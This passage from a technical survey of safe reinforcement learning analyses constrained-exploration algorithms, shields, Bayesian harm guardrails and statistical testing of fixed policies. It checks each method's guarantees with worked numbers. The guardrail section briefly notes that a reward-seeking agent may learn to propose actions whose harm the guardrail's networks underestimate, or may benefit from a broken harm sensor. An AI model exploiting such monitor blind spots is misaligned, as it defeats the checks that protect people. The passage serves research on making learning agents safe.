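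DOPE, the algorithm of Bura and colleagues, requires a known safe policy and again guarantees zero violation. It encourages exploration by giving a bonus for unfamiliar actions and by planning with the most favorable transition model in the uncertainty set. That model can understate cost, so the cost penalty has to cover this error too. In one test, a media-streaming system could use a fast connection for at most half of its ten steps on average. DOPE never broke this limit, and its regret came to grow only as √K, while that of OptPess-LP was still growing in proportion to K. An algorithm without pessimism learned faster than either but broke the limit.

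*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduces the penalty further. DOPE sets its penalty as if an error in any transition could change future cost by as much as H, but future cost cannot vary that much at every step. The paper shows that the variances of future cost sum to at most 2H² over an episode, whereas a simpler argument gives a bound of H³. Its algorithm, DOPE+, therefore replaces a factor of 2H in the main part of the penalty with 8√H, which is smaller when episodes last more than 16 steps.

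The table omits constants and logarithms, and g is the gap d − c₀. The last column shows when each regret rate falls below 10 per episode, the largest possible loss, again for 10 states, two actions, 10 steps and g = 0.05.

| Algorithm | Known in advance | Violation | Regret rate | Informative after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | A strictly safe policy | None | H³√(\|S\|³\|A\|K)/g | 8 billion episodes |
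| OptPess-PrimalDual | Only its cost c₀ | Bounded total | H³√(\|S\|³\|A\|K)/g | 8 billion |
| DOPE | A strictly safe policy and its cost | None | H³\|S\|√(\|A\|K)/g | 800 million |
| DOPE+ | A strictly safe policy and its cost | None | H^2.5 \|S\|√(\|A\|K)/g | 80 million |

No algorithm can have a lower rate than H^1.5 √(|S||A|K), even without a constraint. DOPE+ matches this dependence on H when g is proportional to H. Its rate is much higher when the gap is small, as on the ledge.

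Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a three-state problem with 30 steps per episode. Over 200,000 episodes, neither algorithm broke the constraint, and DOPE+ had lower regret. The penalty in their theorem also includes a term of about 10⁴H²|S|²/N times a squared logarithm. Even for an action taken in all 200,000 episodes, this term exceeds 100,000, while the true cost of a step is at most 1. With that penalty, the agent would have kept its starting policy throughout, so the experiment must have used smaller constants than the theorem requires.

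### One policy, many sampled models

When states are continuous, the uncertainty set is often a Gaussian-process band, and searching every function in the band for the worst one is generally intractable. In Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning, Vignola and colleagues replace this search with a finite number of checks. Before training, the method draws M random functions f¹, …, f^M from the Gaussian process. Each one is a complete model of how the robot might move. In every episode, the policy has to satisfy

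J_C(π, f^m) ≤ d − Δ for every m from 1 to M.

Most of these models can be quite unrealistic. The proof needs only one that stays within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics at every state and action. Nobody has to know which one it is, because the policy has to be safe under all of them. The margin Δ covers the remaining difference between that model and the truth:

Δ = ζ √d_x T² C_max/σ_w.

Here d_x is the number of state coordinates, T is the number of steps, C_max is the largest cost of a step, and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise.

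After each episode, the method computes a new Gaussian-process band and moves any part of a sampled function outside the band to the band's nearest edge. If the band contains the true function, this can only bring the samples closer to it. A policy ruled out because one model predicted a collision may become acceptable once the data contradict that model.

### Exploration as a requirement

Many methods encourage exploration by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the reward, but the size of the bonus needs careful tuning. Vignola and colleagues instead maximize ordinary reward under the average model and require each policy to be informative:

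J_s(π, μ) ≥ d_σ,

where J_s is the expected sum of the model's standard deviations along the path, μ is the average model and d_σ is a threshold. If the policy with the highest reward already passes through enough uncertain states, the requirement changes nothing. If no safe policy can meet it, the model is accurate for all the policies still allowed. Training then stops, and the agent uses the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

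The theory makes five assumptions:

- The noise is independent and Gaussian.
- The difference between the true dynamics and a known prior model has a norm of at most B, and B is known.
- At least one policy stays below the cost limit by a fixed amount under every model in the initial band.
- The prior model and the kernel vary smoothly.
- The information that new observations can add grows slowly enough.

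The first three assumptions are enough for safety, meaning that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost of at most d. Single episodes may still exceed d. The third assumption supplies the safe starting policy, and the margin Δ must be smaller than the gap between that policy's expected cost and d.

If all five assumptions hold, training ends after a finite number of episodes with a policy whose reward is within ε of the best one the agent can reach. The agent can reach a policy only if it meets the limit with some room to spare and is connected to a safe starting policy by a continuous path of policies that also meet the limit with room to spare. If a robot is stable when it walks slowly or runs fast but falls at speeds in between, the method may never discover that running fast is safe.

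### How many models the guarantee needs

The required number of samples follows from the probability that a single sample is close to the truth. Let e^(−φ(ζ)) be the probability that a random function with mean zero stays within ζ of zero everywhere. The small-ball exponent φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. For a true function with norm at most B, the exponent increases by at most B²/2 in each coordinate. A sample is therefore close in all d_x coordinates with probability at least

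p = e^(−d_x(B²/2 + φ(ζ))).

All M samples miss with probability at most (1 − p)^M, which is no more than δ if

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

If φ(ζ) = 3 and B = 2, then p is e^(−10) with two state coordinates, and 95% confidence that at least one sample is close requires about 66,000 samples. With four coordinates, p is e^(−20), and the number rises to about 1.5 billion. The full safety guarantee needs more samples, because either the band or the sampling can fail. For 95% confidence overall, δ has to be 0.025, which requires about 81,000 samples with two coordinates.

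Even these numbers may be far too low, because a useful margin requires a very small ζ. Suppose an episode has 50 steps, each step has a cost of at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the state has two coordinates. To keep Δ at 1, ζ can be no larger than 0.00003. If the prior standard deviation is 1, a function drawn from the prior has only about a 0.00002 probability of being that close to zero at any one input. This makes φ at least 10.7 and M more than 300 billion. A larger ζ needs fewer samples, but it also increases the margin, which rules out more policies.

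Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian-process experiments. In the two-dimensional example with φ = 3, the formula guarantees only a 0.14% probability that at least one sample is close to the truth. In four dimensions, this falls to about one in 16 million. These are lower bounds, so the actual probabilities may be higher, but the theorem does not guarantee with any useful confidence that the experimental policies are safe.

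A small number of samples would be easier to justify if the true dynamics were a random draw from the same Gaussian process. As in the earlier ensemble example, the true cost of a policy chosen in advance would then exceed its cost under all 30 samples with probability at most 1/31. But the policy is trained to do well on those samples, which can raise this probability. A robot's dynamics are also fixed and may not resemble a typical draw. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee covers any fixed dynamics that meet their assumptions, which is why it needs so many samples.

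### Results in simulation and on a car

The Gaussian-process experiments used two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum with a limit on its speed and balancing a pole on a cart with a limit on the cart's position. In five training runs per task, the policy stayed within the limit in every episode and earned close to the highest possible reward. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks.

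These runs departed from the theory in other ways too. The planner handled the constraints with fixed penalties instead of strictly enforcing them. The main runs drew a new random transition at each step, whereas the proof requires each sampled function to stay the same for a whole episode. A separate comparison included a version with fixed functions, which broke no limits either. A third version, which drew new functions after each episode, had small violations on the cart task.

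For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues used the heuristic version described earlier, which replaces the Gaussian process with five neural networks. They tested it on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task. It satisfied the constraints throughout training. On the cart task, using more than five networks widened the safety margin and slightly reduced reward.

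The race car mentioned earlier received commands 60 times a second and had to drive around tires to reach a goal. Cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 per episode allowed light contact. In three runs of 75 episodes each, the car improved on its starting policy without breaking this limit, but three runs on one car are too few to tell how often the method would fail on another machine.

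### Exploring first and earning later

ActSafe, a method by As and colleagues, explores before it pursues reward. For a set number of episodes, the agent ignores reward and runs the safe policy that visits the most uncertain states. It then switches to the safe policy with the highest reward. Exploring first matters because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and an agent that pursues reward from the start may never collect the data needed to show that this policy is safe.

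The theory uses assumptions similar to those of Vignola and colleagues and guarantees safety in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. In principle, the agent adds a policy to the safe set if it is similar enough to one already there. It takes the worst-case cost of the known policy, adds a bound on how much the difference between the two could increase cost, and checks that the total is within the limit. The number of exploration episodes needed for near-optimal reward grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by 64 or more.

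In simulations with a Gaussian process, ActSafe incurred no cost during exploration but earned less reward than versions without pessimism, which did incur cost. On the pendulum task, Vignola and colleagues found that their method learned faster than versions of ActSafe that spent three or five episodes on pure exploration.

As and colleagues also applied ActSafe to robots that navigate by camera, using an ensemble of neural networks. A network with random initial weights cannot identify a safe policy, so the agent first collected data for 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total, without being required to stay safe. Afterward, ActSafe broke its limits much less than the other methods. This warm-up replaces the safe starting policy, so the results apply only where a designer can collect such data in a simulator or under close supervision.

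### Exploration without a model

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q, which trains several critics to estimate future reward and cost instead of learning a model of the environment. To explore, COX-Q shifts the policy's usual action in a direction that could increase reward. If estimated cost is already above the limit, it changes the direction so that neither estimate gets worse.

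COX-Q also limits the size of the shift. If the estimated cost is 8, the limit is 10, and each unit of shift adds 4 to the estimate, the largest allowed shift is 0.5. But if the true cost is already 12, that shift moves the agent further over the limit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not effectively control cost while the estimates are poor, especially early in training.

This problem appeared in the navigation tasks, where costs were rare. The critics underestimated cost at first, and the agent exceeded its cost limit during both training and testing. In running tasks with a speed limit, where every violation produced an immediate cost, the average cost during training stayed near or below the cost limit.

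Li and colleagues also tested COX-Q in simulated traffic, training each method once per scenario. The table compares it with Wu and colleagues' CAL, which plans with an upper estimate of cost, and with ORAC, which explores optimistically but does not limit cost during training. Each cell gives the number of collisions and off-road events in 512,000 training steps, excluding the first 5,120, followed by the number of collisions in 2,000 test episodes.

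| Scenario | COX-Q | CAL | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,665, 99 | 1,544, 186 | 3,215, 97 |
| Intersection | 1,123, 12 | 739, 23 | 3,589, 18 |
| T-junction | 1,794, 21 | 1,675, 36 | 3,837, 28 |

COX-Q had at most about half as many training accidents as ORAC. CAL had even fewer, but its final policies collided more often. ORAC had few test collisions when overtaking partly because it was too cautious, running out of time in 887 of the 2,000 episodes.

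The cost limit in these tests was almost zero, and every method repeatedly exceeded it while learning. COX-Q can reduce the number of accidents in a simulator, but it does not keep an agent safe from the first episode, which learning on a real road would require.

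## Checking each action while the agent runs

The methods so far choose a whole policy and then run it. A shield runs alongside the policy and, before each action, removes the options that are too risky. The agent then chooses among the rest.

Checking one action can be much easier than certifying a policy. A certificate must cover every situation that may arise under the policy, while a shield only needs to assess the actions available now and can use new information, such as the ledge being wet. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give this reason for checking at run time in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, since a machine-learning system has far too many possible inputs to test in advance.

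A shield can also ignore whatever does not affect safety. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) built one for a version of Pac-Man in which coins can lie in up to 268 million arrangements. The coins do not affect whether the ghost catches the player, so the shield leaves them out and works with 4,624 states.

### How far ahead a shield has to look

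An action may carry little risk itself but leave the agent with only dangerous options. For example, a shield that blocks any ledge step with a slip probability above 5% would allow all five steps at θ = 0.047, and the robot would fall in 21% of crossings.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of looking further ahead. Their shield allows an action if some series of later actions would keep the risk over the next h steps below 5%. In the "crossroads" task, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other earns more but can end in an accident. In the "gravity" task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well without crashing into it. The table gives the final policy's probability of an unsafe episode, followed by its reward.

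| Lookahead (steps) | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1%, 9.57 | 47.1%, 24.61 |
| 50 | 40.1%, 9.57 | 13.2%, 19.36 |
| 100 | 0.0%, 5.12 | 4.0%, 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0%, 5.12 | 1.5%, 1.24 |

Even with a lookahead of 75 steps, the shielded agent took the risky road at the crossroads just as often as an agent without a shield.

Looking further ahead does not account for risks the agent has already taken. Suppose the robot's route includes two ledges, each with θ = 0.01 and a safe detour. At the first ledge, the shield allows the crossing because the risk is 4.9% if the robot takes the detour at the second. At the second ledge, the risk is again 4.9%, so the shield allows that crossing too. The robot falls in 9.6% of episodes, even though each crossing passed the shield's 5% test.

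### Carrying a violation budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this problem with a violation budget, which caps the probability that the agent breaks the constraint during the rest of the episode. The budget starts at the operator's limit p. In the example with two ledges, a budget of 0.05 allows the first crossing, but only about 0.001 remains if the robot gets across. The second crossing needs 0.049, so the shield sends the robot on the detour almost every time.

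When the transition probabilities are unknown, the method first samples every state-action pair in a simulator and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition. It then works backward through the resulting uncertainty set, as in robust planning, to compute an upper bound β(s) on the probability of reaching a bad state from each state s if the agent acts as safely as possible and the model is the worst one in the set. If β at the starting state exceeds p, the method cannot build a shield from the data.

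During an episode, the shield gives each possible next state s′ a budget v_a(s′), which may depend on the action a. If the current budget is y, the agent may choose its action at random with probabilities ρ(a) as long as

Σ_a ρ(a) max_{P ∈ 𝒫_{s,a}} Σ_{s′} P(s′) v_a(s′) ≤ y, with β(s′) ≤ v_a(s′) ≤ 1.

The worst-case average of the next budget therefore cannot exceed the current budget, and no state receives less than its minimum β. Many divisions of the budget satisfy both conditions. The implementation gives every state its minimum, then adds the same amount to each until it has used up the budget.

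On the original ledge, after one slip in 100 trial steps, β is 0 on the long route and 0.212 at the start of the ledge. The robot may therefore choose the ledge with probability up to 0.05/0.212, or about 24%, which matches the robust plan. If the random draw selects the ledge, the robot's budget rises to 0.212. The 5% limit again holds on average over the draw rather than for each crossing. A shield based on the point estimate θ = 0.01 would allow the ledge every time.

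### Why the budget works

By the paper's soundness theorem, any policy that follows the shield, including one that is still learning, breaks the constraint with probability at most p under every model in the uncertainty set. As in robust planning, this guarantee holds in the real environment with the confidence level of the set.

This holds because the average budget never rises and the budget equals 1 in any bad state. If 6% of episodes reached a bad state, the average budget would be at least 0.06, which is above its starting value of 0.05. A quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is called a supermartingale, and the same argument will support Bengio and colleagues' bound on harm.

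The agent also always has a permitted action. In every state, at least one action has a worst-case average of next β values no higher than the current β, and the agent's budget is always at least the current β. A permitted action may still be quite dangerous if the agent has entered a dangerous state.

A second theorem concerns reward. If β is exact, every policy that is safe across the uncertainty set has an equivalent that the shield allows, so the shield gives up no more reward than the worst-case requirement itself. If β is too high by up to e and total reward always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most 2Bε, where

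ε = e/(e + p − β(start)).

With B = 10, an error of 0.001 and a gap of 0.05 between p and β(start), the loss is at most 0.39. (If the shield groups several states together, as in Pac-Man, the theorem needs a further condition on how it groups them.)

The guarantee is much weaker relative to the best safe policy for the true model. Then ε includes another term, ηH/(κ + ηH), where η is the largest error in any next-state distribution, H is an upper bound on the expected time until the outcome is settled, and κ is the margin by which some policy is safe under every model in the set. For η = 0.001, H = 100 and κ = 0.05, this term is 0.67, and the possible loss is 13 out of a maximum of 20. The safety guarantee does not depend on this term.

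It does depend on knowing which transitions are possible. A Clopper–Pearson interval cannot show that an unseen fall is impossible, however many samples the analyst draws. The paper therefore assumes either that the analyst knows all possible transitions or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.01 and an error allowance of 0.00025 per transition, as in the earlier ten-state example, the analyst needs about 895 samples of a state–action pair with only one observed outcome to rule out others.

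### Robust shields against point estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their robust shield on two versions of each of three tasks: streaming media, crossing a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. They compared it with a shield that used the true probabilities and one that used point estimates. The robust and point-estimate shields used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair, and the robust shields had an overall confidence level of 95%.

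With small and moderate samples, the point-estimate shield often broke the safety limit but frequently earned high rewards. The robust shield met the limit wherever the researchers could build it, but earned less. With more samples, its reward approached that of a shield that used the true probabilities. On a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield was possible.

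These results agree with the theorem but are not precise enough to check it. Four of the six tasks allowed violations in up to half of all episodes. The other two had limits of 5% in ordinary Pac-Man and 1% in a version of the bomb task where the agent had to reach a medic soon after touching a bomb. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, with three training runs per setting. Even 45 episodes without a violation would give a 95% upper bound of 6.4% on the violation rate, which is above both of these stricter limits.

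The method also relies on a simulator to collect data safely. At 20,000 samples per pair, the Pac-Man shield would need 92 million samples for each available action, many of them with the ghost close by. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead computes a worst-case shield from a fixed data set, which avoids new risks but leaves wide intervals where data are sparse.

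### Updating the shield during training

Brorholt and colleagues start without data and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. If no action meets the 5% limit, the shield allows actions whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

In the gravity task, the final policy of an agent without a shield was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. The adaptive shield reduced this to about 4%, close to the 4.5% achieved with the true probabilities, but reward fell from 30.35 to 8.27.

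In one task, where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, pessimistic shields led to less safe final policies than some shields that assumed the most favorable plausible probabilities. The agent had found an imperfect route early and flown it often, so the intervals for that route were narrow. It had rarely tried safer routes, so their intervals were wide, and the pessimistic shield kept the agent on the familiar route.

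To reduce this problem, the agent takes a random action 5% of the time, which may be one the shield would block. This gives the shield data about actions it would otherwise exclude forever, but the shield therefore does not guarantee safety during training.

### Adapting to hidden parameters

A robot may also face a different surface or carry a different load in each episode. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for environments where gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping vary between episodes and the agent cannot observe them.

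Before training the policy, they train a set of neural networks g₁, …, g_k on data from many such environments. The model predicts the next state as

ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a).

The networks stay fixed during an episode, and only the coefficients b change. The agent fits them by least squares to the transitions it has just observed, which takes little computing time. The coefficients describe the combined effect of friction and mass on movement, but the method never estimates either one separately. The policy receives the coefficients as additional inputs, so it can adapt as well.

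If the robot is close enough to a hazard to need a check, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each one leads. When the constraint is a minimum distance from obstacles, the safety score of an action is

predicted distance − required distance − 2Γ,

where Γ is a margin for prediction error. The factor of 2 covers errors in both the robot's position and the obstacle's. Conformal prediction sets Γ from recent errors, with a target of exceeding it in only 2% of steps. Suppose an action would leave the robot 0.30 meters from an obstacle and the required distance is 0.20. With Γ = 0.03 the score is 0.04 and the action passes. On an unfamiliar surface that doubles Γ, the score is −0.02 and the action fails. If every action fails, the robot takes the one with the highest score.

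The paper proves that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds Γ, and ε̄ is the long-run share of steps at which no action passes. With δ = 0.02 and ε̄ = 0.1, the bound is 11.8%. Nothing in the theorem limits ε̄, so a robot that is often cornered has almost no guarantee.

Even with ε̄ = 0, a bound on the share of steps is too weak for the ledge, where a risk of 2% per step exceeds the operator's limit. The theorem also assumes that the error margin holds for the action the shield selects. But the shield favors high scores, so it tends to select actions for which the model overestimates the distance, much as an agent that chooses the lowest cost estimate tends to pick an action whose cost is underestimated. According to a remark accompanying the proof, the first 100 steps of an episode are used to collect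 calibration data, so the margin is missing when the agent has the least information about its surroundings.

The experiments used two simulated robots on four tasks each, with three training runs per method. The tests used hidden parameters outside the training range and more obstacles than in training. Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a training objective that discourages high-cost actions. This combination balanced reward and violations better than six other methods, even though those methods received the true parameters. Constrained policy optimization and *Saute RL* also had few violations but earned less reward. The full check ran in 7% to 29% of steps, and the whole method added 5% to 45% to the running time.

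Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" when the training data do not cover extreme conditions. They recommend using the shield as one of several safety measures and reporting how often it intervenes. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) controls inference errors more closely. Each episode has a fixed safety budget, and the agent learns which measurements to combine and when to use the budget to better estimate the unknown parameters.

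### A bound on harm from many theories

Bengio and colleagues consider a more general setting, in which the agent has a list of complete theories about how the world works. Each theory has a prior probability, which the agent updates as data arrive. Each theory also gives a probability of harm for any proposed action.

Bengio and colleagues use the highest of these predictions among the theories that remain plausible, because the average can be low even when the one correct theory predicts disaster. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail rejects the action if any theory they keep predicts a probability of harm above a threshold C. A small α keeps many theories and makes the guardrail cautious, while α = 1 normally keeps only the most probable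 one.

The guarantee requires the true theory to stay on the list of plausible ones. Let p_t be its posterior probability after t observations, and let W_t = 1/p_t. When the agent observes z, Bayes' rule gives

W_{t+1} = W_t · m(z)/P*(z),

where P*(z) is the probability of z under the true theory and m(z) is the average probability of z under all theories, weighted by their current posteriors. Since the true theory generates the data, the expected value of the ratio is

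Σ P*(z) · m(z)/P*(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1.

The expected value of W_{t+1} is therefore at most W_t, so W is a supermartingale. In 1939, Jean Ville proved that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at W₀ has at most a W₀/λ probability of ever reaching λ. For example, a gambler who plays only fair or unfavorable games has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20.

Here W₀ = 1/p₀. Setting λ = 1/(δp₀) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δp₀. The combined posterior in the ranking rule cannot exceed 1, so the rule keeps every theory with a posterior of at least α. If α < δp₀, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays on the list and the highest probability of harm predicted by any listed theory is never below the true probability.

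Suppose the robot considers only θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.02, with equal prior probabilities. For δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.025. With α = 0.024 and C = 0.05, the guardrail rejects the ledge as long as θ = 0.02 remains plausible, because at that value the robot would fall in 9.6% of crossings. The robot needs about 365 trial steps without a slip to exclude θ = 0.02. The exact binomial bound needs only 293 such steps and does not restrict θ to two values, but it requires the operator to fix the number of steps in advance. The Bayesian guarantee holds however often the robot checks, and the observations do not have to be independent.

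When observations are independent and identically distributed, a simpler rule uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, that theory's predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the true one, but the result does not include a bound on how much data is needed.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" with unknown average rewards. Their bandit had ten arms, each described by ten binary features. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list, so there were 1,024 possible theories about what was on the list. If any single reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set the threshold at the typical average reward of the best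 arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards were also the most likely to cause an explosion.

The experiments ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 actions for each guardrail and several values of C. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. Reward rose with α at first, but at C = 0.1 it began to fall when α was high because so many episodes ended early. Intermediate values of α did about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

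Another guardrail used the true probability of harm. It almost eliminated explosions when the threshold C was small, but not when C was 0.1, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each lead to an explosion in 93% of episodes. To keep the risk of an episode below 5%, every action would need a risk below about 0.2%. A threshold on single actions therefore has the same weakness as a shield without memory, and controlling the risk of a whole episode requires something like a violation budget.

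The researchers also measured how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For large α, this happened far more often than the theory guarantees. But when they looked only at actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimates for large α were usually too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions. A guardrail can therefore overestimate harm in most cases and still underestimate it for the actions that are most important to block.

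In this experiment, the guardrail was useful mainly at these less cautious settings, which the theorem does not cover. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005, and there is no guarantee for α above about 0.001.

### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee holds only if the true theory has some prior probability. Suppose the robot considers only θ = 0.005 and θ = 0.01, but the true value is 0.02. As data accumulate, the robot will settle on 0.01 and predict that it falls in 4.9% of crossings, just within the limit, when it actually falls in 9.6%. Adding theories reduces this danger, but it also spreads the prior thinner, so α has to be smaller and the guardrail rejects more actions. A continuous range of values does not solve the problem, because every exact value then has a prior probability of zero.

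The data must also record harm correctly. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts harm with one that predicts recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well. If a fall sensor breaks, the data favor the second theory, and the robot may learn that falls no longer happen. With a small enough α, both theories remain plausible until the first failure. If the first theory also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block an action that would disable it.

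Computing exact posteriors is another obstacle. It is easy for 1,024 theories, but 30 binary features would give more than a billion theories, and realistic theories are far more complex. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the posterior, but they leave open how to correct for the networks' errors. An agent that seeks reward may learn to propose actions whose harm the networks underestimate.

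*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail that uses a conservative threshold to allow for estimation error. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if a system gives a prediction with the odds if it abstains, since abstaining can also cause harm. It withholds the prediction if giving it would raise the logarithm of the odds by a set amount. With a threshold of ln 2, for example, it would block a prediction that raised the probability of harm from 1% to 2%.

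In the bandit experiment, an episode ended when the guardrail rejected every action. A moving car or an aircraft in flight cannot stop so easily. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, therefore train a backup policy that ignores reward and minimizes cost under the worst plausible model. At each step, their filter picks the action closest to the main policy's proposal from those that would still let the backup policy keep the expected cost low under every plausible model. Training has already estimated the backup policy's future cost, so the filter only has to search over a single step. If noise pushes the system outside the region where the filter works, the backup policy takes over.

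In 100 simulated episodes of 1,000 steps, the filter prevented all violations on two tasks, controlling an aircraft's pitch and limiting the speed of a running robot. A competing planner also avoided violations with the robot, which can slow down by doing nothing, but not with the aircraft, which needed the learned backup policy. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and assumes that the true dynamics are among the plausible models and that the backup policy steadily reduces expected cost. The experiments, however, used an ensemble of five neural networks with no stated confidence level.

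Some states may have no suitable backup policy. Halfway along the ledge, the robot is as likely to slip going back as going forward, so the shield has to block the crossing before the first step.

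## Verifying a fixed policy by repeated runs

Robust plans and shields keep a policy within its limit only if their assumptions about the environment hold. A team can check the finished policy more directly by running it many times and counting violations:

1. Freeze the policy, along with its shield and any other software that affects its actions.
2. Decide on the number of runs, the confidence level and the definition of a violation before the first run.
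3. Start each run from a new situation, drawn in the same way as in real use.
4. Count the runs with a violation and compute an upper confidence bound on the violation rate.
5. Approve the policy if the bound is within the limit.

A policy that adapts during a run can also take this test, as long as the team resets it before each new run.

The bound in step 4 should be exact, like the Clopper–Pearson bound, because common approximations fail when violations are rare. The usual normal approximation uses a margin of error proportional to √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed violation rate and n is the number of runs. If no run has a violation, this margin is zero, so the upper bound on the violation rate is also zero, even after only three runs. *AnyRank* (2026), which presents a method for ranking robot policies, notes that robotics papers typically use procedures valid only for large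 samples, although hardware tests often have too few runs for them.

### How many clean runs a limit requires

The simplest test approves a policy only if every run is clean. If the true violation rate is p, then n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. To keep the chance of approving a policy at the limit p down to δ, the team needs (1 − p)^n ≤ δ, which means

n ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − p).

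The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − p) is negative. A policy with a higher violation rate is even less likely to pass. For a limit of 5% at 95% confidence, the formula gives 58.4, so the team needs 59 clean runs. The table shows other limits.

| Limit on the violation rate | Clean runs, 95% confidence | Clean runs, 99% confidence | Runs with one violation allowed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
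| 5% | 59 | 90 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so 95% confidence requires about 3/p runs without a violation. A limit ten times stricter therefore requires about ten times as many runs, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

On the ledge, 59 clean crossings contain 295 steps, about the same as the 293 slip-free steps calculated earlier. But counting whole crossings requires fewer assumptions. The crossings must be independent, but slips within a crossing can be correlated, and some of the five positions can be more slippery than others. In an earlier example, a team wrongly certified a ledge with one icy position because it had tested only the other four. On that ledge, the robot would pass a test of 59 complete crossings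 only 3% of the time.

### Good policies can fail the test

The 59-run test protects the operator against bad policies, but it also rejects many good ones. If θ is 0.002, the robot falls in 1% of crossings, a fifth of the limit. The chance of 59 crossings without a fall is 0.99^59, or 55%, so this policy fails the test almost half the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a policy needs a violation rate below about 0.18%.

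A failed test therefore does not show that a policy is unsafe. After one violation in 59 runs, the 95% upper bound is 7.8%, which is above the limit, but the observed rate is only 1.7%.

A test's power is the probability that it approves an acceptable policy. A team can increase it by planning more runs and allowing some violations. Each test in the next table has at most a 5% chance of approving a policy whose violation probability is at the 5% limit.

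| Violations allowed | Runs | Chance of passing with a true rate of 1% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% |
| 5 | 208 | 98% | 76% |
| 9 | 311 | Over 99% | 90% |

The team has to choose one of these tests before it starts. If it tries the 59-run test, sees one violation and extends the trial to 93 runs, its overall error rate will exceed 5%.

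Policies close to the limit need far more runs, because the number grows with the inverse square of the gap between the policy and the limit. For θ = 0.01, the 630,000 trial steps calculated earlier correspond to about 130,000 crossings. A designer who wants a policy to pass a test of reasonable size should therefore train it to a stricter limit than the operator requires.

### Test-driving and rare accidents

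Testing for very rare harm before release can take an impractical amount of time. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-violation formula to self-driving cars, counting each mile as one run. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

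Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then without a fatality. The 95% upper confidence bound on the fatality rate from that record is 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the rate for human drivers.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, sufficient only if no fatality occurs. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a fatality rate equal to the human one to within 20% would take about 96 fatalities, or 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive. If the cars' true fatality rate were 20% below the human rate, they would have to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating an improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries. The minimum for injuries was much lower, however, at about 4 million miles, based on a rate of 77 reported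 injuries per 100 million miles.

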